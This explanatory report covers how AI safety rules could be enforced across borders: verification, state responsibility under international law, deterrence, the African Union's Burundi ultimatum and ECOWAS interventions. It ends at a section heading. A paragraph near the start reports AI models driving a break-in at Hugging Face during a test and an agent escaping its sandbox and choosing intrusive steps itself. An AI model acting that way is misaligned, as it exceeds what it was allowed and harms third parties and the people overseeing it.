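# Enforcing AI safety standards across national borders

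## What it takes to enforce a rule across borders

Enforcing AI safety standards across national borders means making developers or governments in other countries follow a safety rule, or penalising them for breaking it. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build AI models at or near the highest current capability. Each has a host state, whose law governs the company or its data centres, but its models affect people in many other countries. International bodies already have some power to inspect or penalise in other fields, such as nuclear material and chemical weapons. Whether governments could give a similar body power over AI developers, or over their host states, is an open legal and political question.

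Suppose a company in one country trains a model that can write and run code, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) built on that model disables a hospital's network in another country. The second country's parliament can make the act a crime, and its courts can often claim jurisdiction, because a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that has effects on its territory. But its police and inspectors cannot enter the data centre, copy the company's records or switch the model off unless the host state agrees, because no state may exercise its powers on another's territory without a rule that allows it.

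The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction and that some might be impossible to link to any. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), cross-border harm is built into the way companies supply AI, and liability rules that stop at the border will become less and less adequate. Tony Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, gives an example that involves no attacker: cancer-detection software, trained on data from rich countries, that misdiagnoses patients with darker skin in poorer ones.

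Even a court with jurisdiction may lack a suitable offence. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had driven a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*). In *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer considered how British law would treat such an attack. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person who causes an act can be liable as if they had done it themselves. A prosecutor must still identify human conduct done with knowledge, intention or recklessness, which is hard when the agent chose the intrusive steps itself. The Act has no express provision for an attack that the operator neither intended nor knew about.

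International bodies with relevant expertise face a different obstacle because they lack authority over AI developers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and a treaty-based inspection system. But as Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, it cannot make a private company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations or consult the organisation before a release. Its member states gave it powers only over chemicals and the places that handle them.

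### From standard to penalty

There are several separate jobs between writing a safety rule and penalising someone for breaking it, and different people may do each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers an example of such a rule, which would require a developer to test each new frontier model for how much it would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model at scale.

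Standard-setting means agreeing on that text, the tests and the passing score. A standard can be easy to check and still miss its purpose. Inspectors might prove that a company trained a model with fewer than a given number of computing operations, even though nobody knows whether models below that limit are safe. Baker and colleagues leave that problem to separate research and concentrate on verification, which means checking whether the parties follow the rule.

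To verify compliance with this rule, inspectors have to confirm that the model a developer presents for testing is the one it trained and runs, and that the test results are genuine. They also have to check that nobody is running an undeclared project, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. The methods that Baker and colleagues examine include security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Governments could begin with the methods that rely on people, although nobody knows how well these would work against a state determined to hide something. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical methods.

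Someone must then decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. This is a separate step because evidence is often partial and a party can refuse inspection. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a party that won't cooperate has something to hide. They add that an AI treaty could define refusal as a procedural breach. Inspectors who are denied access could then still report a violation.

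Once a violation has been found, enforcement can take the form of penalties, lost benefits or force. In a September 2026 interview with Sonntagsblatt (*KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*), the Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky distinguished fines, which give a company a reason to keep the rule, from liability, which determines who pays after damage has happened. She considers liability for cross-border AI harm insufficiently regulated so far.

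Keeping verification separate from enforcement also guards against abuse. If a chip feature could report a forbidden training run and halt it, whoever controlled that feature could shut down a rival's data centre on a pretext. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

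Verification can help enforce an agreement between rivals. Two powerful states may each hold back on a dangerous kind of AI development as long as each can see the other doing the same. If one detects cheating, it can drop its own restraint, and the cheater loses what it gained from the agreement. A small country without frontier developers can't respond this way, so it depends much more on penalties imposed by other states or an international body.

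### The developer and the host state

An international rule can target the developer, the host state or both. Treaties usually reach companies through the state. In *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Figueroa (2025) writes that public international law deals mainly, though not exclusively, with what states owe, and he considers its categories a poor match for the AI industry. Staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, say more bluntly in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law does not bind companies. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights call on firms to prevent and reduce harm, but no international body can enforce them.

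Typically, the host state promises in a treaty that developers on its territory will meet a standard, then passes a national law requiring them to do so. A national regulator inspects the developer and can fine it or stop a release. If the regulator does nothing, the other parties to the treaty take the matter up with the host state. This arrangement is practical because the host state has the courts, the police and physical access to the data centres. Its weakness is that enforcement depends on a government that may want its own developers to win.

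Without a specific treaty, other states would find it hard to hold the host state responsible for what a private developer does. The usual tests come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001 and that form the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2002). These articles are not a treaty; the Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of a company counts as the state's own in only a few situations that matter here:

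- national law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, and it is acting in that capacity (Article 5)
- the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8)
- the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

None of these covers a developer that releases an unsafe model for commercial reasons, though Article 8 covers one that runs a cyber operation on its government's instructions.

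The host state can also breach an obligation by failing to act, since Article 2 covers omissions, but it is hard to identify an obligation that it has failed to meet. The Partnership on AI's staff, writing in Just Security, argue that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. They see another gap because state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may be hard to foresee. A treaty could remove much of this doubt by obliging each host state to license frontier developers, admit inspectors and stop any release that fails its tests. A government that then did nothing would be in breach through its own conduct. It could not plead that its national law gave it no power over the company, because Article 32 rules out internal law as an excuse.

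Who bears a penalty also depends on whether the regulator targets the developer or its host state. An outside regulator can fine a developer or bar it from sales only to the extent that the developer has assets or customers within the regulator's reach. *AI regulation*, an article by Filippo Lancieri and colleagues, models the contest between regulators and AI companies as a game in which a company may comply, evade the rules or leave the jurisdiction. Companies can also share their gains with a government that keeps its rules light, which gives that government a reason to protect them. Fining only the developer does not remove that reason. Penalising the host state does change its incentives, but it also causes a dispute between governments and harms people who have nothing to do with AI. Vöneky leaves open whether the company, the state or both should be held responsible for serious harm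 across borders.

### What international law permits

States are free to accept or refuse almost any restriction by treaty. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice (1986) found nothing to prevent a state from binding itself by agreement, even on a domestic matter such as holding elections. It also held that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limits. By the same reasoning, no general rule caps how large a model a country's companies may train, but a country could accept such a cap and the inspections to go with it. Vöneky cites the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties allow unannounced inspections of their research stations.

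An enforceable commitment needs a legal text that identifies who may act on a breach. In 1979, Nicaragua's new government pledged to hold free elections, but the International Court of Justice later read the pledge as political, not legally binding. The court added that even a binding pledge would have been made to the Organization of American States, which alone had the power to monitor it. The United States could not enforce it in the organisation's place, especially not by methods the organisation itself could not use. Summit statements and company pledges on AI safety have the same problem.

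Other countries have little room to impose a rule on a state that has not accepted it. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which allows the Security Council to bind states if none of its five permanent members uses its veto. Customary international law also forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs, and in the Nicaragua judgment the International Court of Justice described this duty as covering groups of states as well as single ones. Governments worried about a foreign AI project therefore gain no right to intervene by forming a coalition.

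Under Article 20 of the Commission's articles, an act that would otherwise wrong a state is lawful if that state validly consents and the act stays within the limits of the consent. Governments can therefore agree in advance to a conditional intervention right, which is a power to act inside a state once a stated condition occurs, without asking again at the time. Article 20 contains no detailed rules for consent given years ahead, so the treaty has to define the condition and the permitted action precisely.

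A state injured by another's breach may also take countermeasures, suspending an obligation it owes the offender in order to make the offender comply. For example, if a host state let a developer skip the tests that a treaty required, an injured state might suspend tariff concessions it owed to the host. The Commission's articles, as annexed by the UN General Assembly, strictly limit this remedy. The injured state must first call on the offender to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not threaten or use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must stop once the offender has complied.

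Countermeasures also require a wrongful act by a state, so harm from a private developer does not justify them unless the host state has itself breached a duty. Injured states are the only ones the articles expressly allow to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, when a state breaks an obligation owed to a group of states, all the other members count as injured if the breach radically changes the position of every one of them. A secret training run that violated an agreed limit might qualify if it gave one party a decisive lead. Under Article 48, states that are not injured may still demand that the offender stop if the obligation protects a collective interest. Article 54 leaves open what "lawful measures" they may take to back up the demand. Treaty drafters can avoid this uncertainty by writing their own penalties, because under Article 55, special rules take precedence over the articles.

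A frightened government might plead necessity to justify more drastic action. Article 25 allows this plea only when the act is the sole means of protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned. A government would find it hard to prove that a training run abroad met this standard before any harm had occurred. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and lawyers widely consider the ban on aggressive force to be such a norm.

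Economic pressure is often simpler. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that a state may stop trading with another when it chooses, unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to continue. A government with no such obligation can stop selling chips to a country or buying AI services from it without proving a breach. States that have trade agreements with each other have less freedom to do this.

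### When a penalty deters

Legal authority to impose a penalty does not by itself make cheating a bad bet. A developer or host state that weighs costs against benefits will consider how likely the penalty is as well as how large. In a simplified form of the reasoning that economists apply to crime, a penalty deters if

d × v × c × S > G

Here G is the gain from cheating and S is the size of the penalty, both in the same units and as the potential cheater values them. The chance of detection is d, the chance that the responsible body decides to act on a detected breach is v, and the chance that its members carry out that decision is c. The left-hand side is the penalty the cheater should expect on average.

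The figures in the following illustration are invented and do not describe any real regime. The gain from cheating is 10 throughout.

| Situation | d | v | c | S | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | Cheating pays |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | Cheating breaks even |
| Body more willing to act | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 | 14.4 | Cheating loses |

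In the starting case, inspectors catch four cheaters in five and the penalty is four times the gain. Cheating is still profitable because members apply the penalty to only one detected breach in four. Even perfect inspection would only bring the cheater to break-even. Raising v, the share of detected breaches that members penalize, to 0.9 makes cheating clearly unprofitable without any change in detection. The threshold for v in this example is 0.625.

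Raising the penalty S to 60, with d and v at their starting values, gives an expected penalty of 12, which is enough to deter cheating. But the governments that impose a penalty usually lose trade or risk retaliation themselves, and they may hesitate more as the penalty grows. If the heavier penalty lowered v from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected penalty would fall to 9.6 and would no longer deter cheating. Spending on verification may raise v as well as d, because members find it harder to vote against acting when the evidence is clear.

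Both v and c depend on political will, meaning that the governments whose votes, money or forces a penalty requires are willing to accept the burden of imposing it. Vöneky told Sonntagsblatt that lawyers can turn an agreed goal or red line into fairly watertight rules, but that the political and social will to regulate is missing. The condition lends her point some support, because if either v or c is close to zero, no improvement in the treaty's inspection clauses will produce deterrence.

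The condition leaves out some things that matter for AI. A developer or government that expects a decisive lead from a forbidden model may put G so high that no available penalty exceeds it. Delay also weakens a penalty, particularly if the cheater can use the model to strengthen its position in the meantime. The calculation assumes that someone chose to break the rule, so it is less useful for accidents that nobody foresaw, although penalties for skipping tests or neglecting security can still make accidents less likely. However, many states and companies keep rules for reasons unrelated to penalties, such as reputation or an interest in the rule's survival, so compliance can be wide even when a regime doesn't meet the condition.

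Nobody can measure v and c directly, but the terms and history of an existing enforcement power give some indication of them. The terms specify a trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone may use the power. Inspectors can prove that some triggers have occurred, while others require a political judgement by governments. The terms also specify who decides that the trigger has occurred and who can block the decision. A state with a blocking vote, or a close ally that has one, faces a v near zero however strong the evidence. Customs officers, bank regulators, soldiers or others must then carry out the decision, and c depends on the burden this puts on them. The history shows how often governments have used the power when the trigger appeared to be present. A long period without use is ambiguous on its own, since members may have obeyed because they feared the power or ignored the rule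 because they expected nobody to use it.

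## The right to intervene in the African Union and in West Africa

African governments have already written a conditional right of intervention into a treaty. Article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act, the founding treaty of the African Union (AU), lets the AU intervene in a member state, even against its government's wishes, if the AU's Assembly so decides in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Since replacing the Organisation of African Unity in 2002, the AU has threatened to use this right against a government once, in Burundi in December 2015, and the AU backed down six weeks later. The West African bloc ECOWAS has a broader power to intervene and has sent troops under it, though not every time it threatened to.

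### Who decides under Article 4(h)

The Assembly, which consists of the members' heads of state and government, decides whether to intervene. It acts by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of all members, which meant 36 of 54 votes at the time of the Burundi crisis.

A smaller body, the Peace and Security Council, deals with crises as they arise. It has fifteen member states, whose ambassadors in Addis Ababa attend most of its meetings. The Council can send a peace operation to any country whose government agrees. If the government refuses, the Council can only recommend that the Assembly act under Article 4(h). It makes that recommendation jointly with the chair of the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat. Commission officials also draft most of the Council's decisions.

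The Act names the crimes that permit intervention but does not name a court or investigator to establish that they have happened, so the national leaders in the Assembly have to judge the evidence themselves. It is also unclear how early the Union may act. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene?* (Dersso, 2016) argues that intervention requires evidence that the crimes are happening, or a credible fear that they soon will, and a government that has failed to stop them or cannot.

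Article 4(g) of the same Act forbids member states to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and Article 4(f) forbids them to use or threaten force against each other. As worded, these clauses are compatible with Article 4(h), because they bind states acting on their own, while 4(h) empowers the Union acting through its Assembly. The tension is political, since non-interference protects the same presidents who vote on an intervention, and each may wonder whether a vote in favour could one day be turned against him. Article 4(j) offers an easier route because it lets a member state ask the Union to intervene on its own territory.

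### Whether the UN Security Council must also agree

Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Under Article 103, obligations in the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act does not mention the Security Council, and lawyers disagree about whether a vote of the Union's Assembly is enough to authorise an intervention.

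The argument that the AU can intervene without Security Council authorization rests on consent, since every AU member agreed to Article 4(h) by joining. On this view, the state has already accepted any intervention within the article's limits, so Article 53 of the UN Charter may not apply. *The African Union and coercive diplomacy* (Wilén and Williams, 2018) reports that the AU's own lawyers claimed to have broken new legal ground. It also reports that the political scientist Ian Hurd understood the article to place sovereignty, to some degree, under the AU's authority.

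Opponents reply that a government that refuses foreign troops today has not consented to them in any ordinary sense, and that states cannot use a regional treaty to release themselves from the UN Charter. The drafting history may support them. Mpunga Biayi and Badinga Citala, in *La compatibilité de l'article 4(h) de l'Acte constitutif de l'Union africaine*, conclude from the article's wording, rationale and origins that the founders did not mean to challenge the UN's system of collective security. Tladi (2022) describes a similar split among other scholars. Maluwa considers the article Africa's most significant recent contribution to international law, while Corten and Koutroulis doubt that it means what its supporters think.

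African governments have taken a middle position. In the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, their common position on UN reform, they accepted that regional organisations should intervene with the Security Council's approval, but added that in urgent cases the approval could come afterwards. Ten years later, when the Peace and Security Council threatened Burundi with intervention, it asked the Security Council for a resolution under Chapter VII. It wanted support for a decision it had already taken, and it wanted the UN to pay for logistics, so the request was not quite an admission that it needed permission. Still, Article 103 is a strong argument against the view that the AU can intervene without UN approval, and the AU has never tested that view by sending troops under Article 4(h) without such approval.

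### The ultimatum to Burundi

Burundi's civil war lasted from 1993 to 2005. The Arusha peace agreement of 2000, which the AU helped guarantee, divided power between Hutu and Tutsi and limited presidents to two terms. In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza ran for a third term. The constitutional court allowed it, reasoning that his first term did not count because parliament, not the voters, had chosen him, though one judge later alleged intimidation. Protests, a failed coup in May and a violent crackdown followed.

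The AU tried milder measures first. It sent envoys, refused to observe the July election and authorised a team of human rights observers and military experts, most of whom Burundi kept out. In October the Peace and Security Council announced travel bans and asset freezes against people fuelling the violence. But *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (International Crisis Group, 2016) found almost a year later that the Commission had still not drawn up a list of names.

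On 11 December 2015, gunmen attacked three military posts in and around Burundi's capital, Bujumbura. Security forces pursued them into nearby neighbourhoods and reportedly rounded up and executed suspects. By the government's own count, at least 87 people died, making it the deadliest episode since the civil war. Investigators from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, who were in the country that week, reported killings, arbitrary arrests and torture. African Union officials in Addis Ababa had the 1994 Rwandan genocide in mind.

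The ambassadors met on 17 December. Burundi was a member of the Council and was due to chair it that month, but the others asked its delegation to leave the room while they deliberated. According to the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2015), they took four steps:

- They authorised an African Prevention and Protection Mission in Burundi, known by its French acronym MAPROBU, with up to 5,000 soldiers and police for a renewable period of six months. Its tasks included protecting civilians under imminent threat and helping to create the conditions for peace talks.
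- They urged the government to confirm within 96 hours that it accepted the mission.
- They decided that, if it refused, they would recommend that the Assembly apply Article 4(h).
- They asked the UN Security Council for a supporting resolution under Chapter VII and for logistics paid from the UN budget.

The ultimatum was weaker than the headlines suggested. A refusal would lead only to a recommendation to the Assembly, which was not due to meet for another six weeks. Two days into the 96 hours, the AU also had no plan for entering the country by force. On 19 December the chair of its Commission, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that staff were preparing the mission on the assumption that Burundi would consent, and she requested UN funding on the same basis. Ban (2015) forwarded her letter to the Security Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General*.

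The Security Council gave it little help. Its members welcomed the AU meeting in a press statement but, according to Crisis Group, only took note "with interest" of the decision itself. They had no advance warning, and nobody could show them an operational plan or troop pledges.

### Burundi's refusal and the January summit

Burundi's parliament unanimously rejected the mission on 21 December. Two days later the foreign minister called it an invasion force in a letter to the AU, and Nkurunziza promised that "every Burundian will stand up and fight against them." This shocked some Commission officials, who had expected him to accept the mission grudgingly.

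The government then sent emissaries across the continent to win over other African leaders. They described the crisis as fairly mild post-election violence that was now under control. At home, the ruling party held demonstrations in support of the army. Burundi supplied thousands of peacekeepers to other countries, mainly to the AU's own mission in Somalia, and ministers argued that such a country didn't need foreign troops.

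Meanwhile the AU softened its message. On 25 December Dlamini-Zuma announced that she had written to Nkurunziza to urge him to consent. On 29 December the Commission offered to discuss the terms of deployment with him. Tanzania's foreign minister, Augustine Mahiga, said publicly that he preferred talks to sending troops. He signed a statement supporting MAPROBU on 8 January but argued against the mission again at the summit. Before the summit opened, the Commission was considering a smaller force with a mandate adjusted to address Burundi's objections.

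On 28 January AU foreign ministers re-elected Burundi to the Peace and Security Council with 38 votes. Dersso suggests that a two-thirds majority may have doubted that the situation was grave. The vote is weak evidence of this, because Central Africa had put forward only Burundi and Chad for its two seats, but it gives little reason to think that 36 governments were ready to send troops against Burundi.

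The Council met again on 29 January, this time at the level of heads of state and government, although most presidents sent ministers or ambassadors. Dersso, who quotes from his own notes of the debate, gives the fullest account. The Commission's peace and security chief, Smail Chergui, asked the Council to appeal once more for Burundi's consent and to show that it was determined to act without that consent. Most members stayed silent, and those who spoke were sceptical. Mahiga said that violence had fallen since December and that a deployment would wreck the talks and cause panic. Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, called the crisis an internal matter and promised to fight a forced deployment "tooth and nail." President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who chaired the meeting, thought it premature to send troops while dialogue remained possible.

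The Commission's draft decision still recommended that the Assembly invoke Article 4(h). Chad and South Africa were among the members that asked for the references to military intervention to be removed. The final text, the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communique* (2016), records a decision "not to deploy MAPROBU" because deployment was premature, and backs the Uganda-led peace talks.

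Chergui raised the mission again in the Assembly on 30 and 31 January. No rule excluded Burundi from that discussion, and its delegation stayed and objected. The Assembly's new chair, President Idriss Déby of Chad, told the Burundians that they could not pretend all was well, but that the AU could not force MAPROBU on them. The leaders decided only to send five of them to Bujumbura to help revive the talks.

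Williams (2016) points out in *The AU's Less Coercive Diplomacy on Burundi* that neither body withdrew the mission's six-month authorisation of December. The mission therefore remained formally authorised after the summit, but nobody deployed it. In July 2016 the UN Security Council approved up to 228 police officers for Burundi, with Angola, China, Egypt and Venezuela abstaining, and Burundi rejected them too. By that September, one project had counted as many as 1,115 deaths in the conflict, and more than 300,000 people had fled abroad.

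### Why the leaders dropped the threat

Wilén and Williams give two main reasons: Burundi's skilful diplomacy, and several African autocrats' resistance to a precedent that might put protecting civilians above sovereignty. Dersso thinks this kind of explanation is incomplete. He emphasises doubts about whether the situation met the article's threshold, the belief that diplomacy might still work, and a faulty procedure.

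The fear of precedent is plausible, and some testimony supports it. Crisis Group concluded from interviews with AU, UN and Western officials that Article 4(h) had alarmed governments criticised for their own human rights records. Several leaders in the region had extended their time in office or were trying to. Uganda's Yoweri Museveni, the mediator, was seeking a fifth term after removing his country's term limits. But the speeches at the summit cannot prove that presidents feared a precedent, because a president who did would have said the crisis was not grave enough, just as one who sincerely believed that would have.

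Dersso's explanation fits the timing better. African leaders were no more democratic in December than in January, yet the Council reversed its position within six weeks. In that time the killing declined, peace talks opened in Uganda on 28 December, and the decision moved from ambassadors to their governments. Williams himself judged that conditions at the end of January probably did not justify forcible intervention on moral or prudential grounds, and the Commission's report to the summit did not make a convincing case that they did.

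Dersso's threshold argument explains why the Assembly was right to hesitate over Burundi in January 2016, but not why Article 4(h) had gone unused until then. If governments had held back only because Burundi's violence fell short of the listed crimes, they should have been more willing to act where those crimes had occurred. Dersso himself mentions the Central African Republic and South Sudan as crises with incidents that amounted to war crimes or crimes against humanity, and the AU did not invoke the article in either.

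The procedure behind the December vote reconciles much of the disagreement. Ambassadors had 24 hours to clear the text with their capitals, and one official told Crisis Group that only about a third did so. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Algeria strongly backed the draft, and Uganda backed it less strongly, but many governments learned afterwards that they had threatened a neighbour with force. By January, no member state was prepared to argue for the mission. The December vote is therefore weak evidence of political will. It reflected the alarm of officials and diplomats in Addis Ababa in the week after a massacre, before the people who controlled the soldiers had considered the matter.

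Even willing governments would have struggled to find the soldiers. The troops were to come from the Eastern Africa Standby Force, a pool of national units that had never deployed. Burundi's own contingent was unavailable, and using Rwanda's was politically impossible because Burundi accused Rwanda of arming Burundian rebels. Uganda and Kenya already had thousands of troops in Somalia. A Western diplomat told Crisis Group that setting up the systems for a Burundi mission would take at least six months. On 30 January the leaders of the standby force's member states authorised its use only if Burundi agreed.

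Burundi's role in Somalia also protected it from pressure. The European Union paid its soldiers there allowances of about $828 a month each, of which their government kept $200. Williams considers the threat to send them home the AU's strongest means of pressure, but the Council did not use it. The AU needed the soldiers in Somalia, and officials feared what thousands of armed men might do if they lost their extra income and returned to a country close to war.

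The threat may still have achieved something. Crisis Group reports that the AU wanted to freeze the crisis and push the government into talks more than it wanted to invade. Williams thinks it plausible that the threat accounts for much of the drop in killings and for the restart of talks, though reported deaths continued at 15 to 22 a week and both sides may have been waiting. If the threat did reduce the violence, that also weakened the case for intervening. But Nkurunziza made no lasting concessions, and Wilén and Williams think the AU would probably find it harder to make such a threat credible again.

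### Whether the AU has ever invoked the article

Accounts conflict on whether the AU has ever acted on Article 4(h). The Institute for Security Studies' *Highlights of PSC decisions in December 2015* describes the Council as authorising MAPROBU under the article, and Dersso writes that the AU expressly relied on it. Tladi, writing in August 2022, considered that the AU had yet to act on it.

Much of the confusion comes from the text of the December decision. To justify the mission, the Peace and Security Council cited its own protocol, including clauses on early response and preventive deployment. It mentioned Article 4(h) only in the paragraph on what would follow a refusal. So the Council authorised a mission that needed consent, and threatened to recommend one without consent if the first was refused.

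The Assembly also cited the article in 2006, in a decision supporting the trial of Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for political killings and torture. Wilén and Williams count this as the article's only earlier use. Habré was long out of office, and trying him required neither troops nor action against an unwilling government. It is therefore accurate to say that Article 4(h) has been "invoked" if that includes a threat by the Council or a citation by the Assembly, but the Assembly has never authorised force under it.

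### The broader power of ECOWAS

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted its rules on intervention in a protocol of December 1999, after its members had fought in the civil wars of Liberia and Sierra Leone. Article 25 lists more grounds for intervention than the AU's Act. ECOWAS may respond to an internal conflict that threatens to cause a humanitarian disaster or endangers peace in the region, to massive violations of human rights, and to the overthrow or attempted overthrow of an elected government. Its Mediation and Security Council may add any other situation it chooses. The council has nine member states and can authorise a military mission by a two-thirds majority of those present, without a vote of all ECOWAS members.

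Article 53 of the UN Charter applies to ECOWAS as it does to the AU. The protocol commits the bloc to inform the UN of any military intervention but does not require it to ask permission first. ECOWAS has usually had another legal argument, because someone with a claim to be the country's lawful leader had asked for help.

#### The Gambia, 2017

Jammeh, who had fiercely defended Burundi's sovereignty, lost an election to Adama Barrow on 1 December 2016. He conceded, then withdrew his concession a week later. ECOWAS sent presidents to persuade him to step down and prepared a force led by Senegal, with contributions from countries including Nigeria and Ghana. ECOWAS officials said it would have about 7,000 troops. The Gambian army had at most a few thousand soldiers, and Senegal surrounds the country except on the coast.

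The AU announced that it would stop recognising Jammeh as president on 19 January 2017, when his term ended. On that day Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and appealed for international help, and the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2337. The resolution backed ECOWAS's efforts, "by political means first", but did not authorise force. Senegalese troops crossed the border within hours. The head of the Gambian army had already said that his men would not fight. ECOWAS paused the advance for a last round of talks, and Jammeh left for Equatorial Guinea on 21 January.

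The legal basis was mainly Barrow's invitation, which is open to challenge because he controlled no territory when he gave it and the Gambian parliament had voted to extend Jammeh's term by 90 days. But almost all other governments recognised Barrow, so these objections made little practical difference.

#### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS gave the officers one week to restore him and said it might use force. It also closed borders and froze assets. The deadline passed without an attack. On 10 August the bloc's leaders ordered the activation of their standby force, and on 18 August an ECOWAS official said the military chiefs had set a date for the operation, which he did not disclose. Côte d'Ivoire promised a battalion of 850 to 1,100 soldiers, but ECOWAS did not invade.

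The coup in Niger plainly met one of ECOWAS's conditions for intervention. In a newspaper article published under his name on 3 August, Bazoum, the recognised president, called on the United States and the rest of the world to help restore constitutional order, though he did not explicitly ask for an invasion. But intervening by force would have been difficult. Niger is vast, its army had years of experience fighting jihadist groups, and the soldiers were holding Bazoum hostage. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso also declared that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves.

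Nigeria would have had to supply much of the force. President Bola Tinubu chaired ECOWAS and had favoured a hard line, but Nigeria's Senate urged him on 5 August to look for a political solution, and politicians from the north feared a war on their border. The AU's Peace and Security Council suspended Niger but only took note of the plan for a standby force. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024, while Bazoum was still in detention. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso formally left the bloc in January 2025, partly because of the failed threat and the sanctions that came with it.

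#### Benin, 2025

Soldiers in Benin announced on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but they had not captured him, and most of the army remained loyal. According to the office of Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, Benin's government made two requests to Nigeria, one for immediate air support and another for surveillance and ground forces under Beninese direction. Nigerian aircraft helped defeat the mutineers the same day.

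ECOWAS ordered parts of its standby force into Benin, naming Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone as contributors. Benin's foreign minister later said about 200 foreign soldiers were in the country. France helped with surveillance and logistics. The protocol allows intervention when there is an attempt to overthrow a government, so it covered this operation, but the sitting government's request would probably have made the operation lawful without any protocol.

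### What separated use from non-use

The AU has also supported force outside Article 4(h). In March 2008, Tanzanian and Sudanese troops led an AU operation on Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, and ousted its ruler, Mohammed Bacar, who had held an illegal election to stay in power. The federal government of the Comoros had asked for help and sent its own soldiers. This makes five cases to compare.

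| Case | Request from a recognised leader | Willing lead country | Expected resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anjouan, 2008 | Yes, the federal government | Tanzania and Sudan | A small island force | Troops removed Bacar |
| Burundi, 2015–16 | No, the government refused | None | A national army | The AU dropped the threat |
| The Gambia, 2017 | Yes, a newly sworn-in president | Senegal | A small army that stood aside | Jammeh left |
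| Niger, 2023 | Yes, a detained president, in general terms | Nigeria, divided at home | A national army with two allies | The threat lapsed |
| Benin, 2025 | Yes, a sitting president | Nigeria | Part of the army | Mutineers lost |

All three operations that went ahead had a request, a willing neighbour and a weak opponent. The proposed intervention in Burundi had none of the three, so it cannot show which mattered most. Niger is more informative because a deposed president had asked for help, the treaty allowed intervention and the organisation had publicly announced its intention, yet the likely toll of a war still stopped the operation. An invitation improves the legal position and makes it easier for other governments to agree, but they must still be willing to send troops.

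Five cases are too few to rule out other causes. No case combines a weak government that refused intervention with a neighbour that was ready to invade, so it is unknown whether a right like Article 4(h) could work against such a government. The cases do show that advance consent has not yet replaced consent at the time of intervention. A host state that joined an AI treaty and later barred the treaty's inspectors would be in Burundi's position, and it would probably have a far stronger army and more allies.

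Fear of setting a precedent also affects the two organisations differently. The African Union's Article 4(h) covers crimes that governments often commit, so a president who votes to use it strengthens a rule that others could use against him. The ECOWAS rule on coups usually protects presidents in office, so a leader who votes to apply it may be protecting himself. The Gambia is a partial exception, because the bloc removed a sitting president there, but its members had already recognised his successor. In Niger, leaders had strong reason to want the precedent but still did not think it justified a war.

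## The UN Security Council's power to compel states

Every state that joins the United Nations promises, under Article 25 of its Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can bind any of the 193 members to a measure that member opposes. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. It ordered every state to pass certain laws against terrorism in 2001 and against weapons of mass destruction in 2004, and in 2011 it authorised the air campaign that helped bring down Libya's government. But during Syria's civil war it repeatedly failed to act because Russia, the Syrian government's ally, used its veto.

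### The steps of Chapter VII

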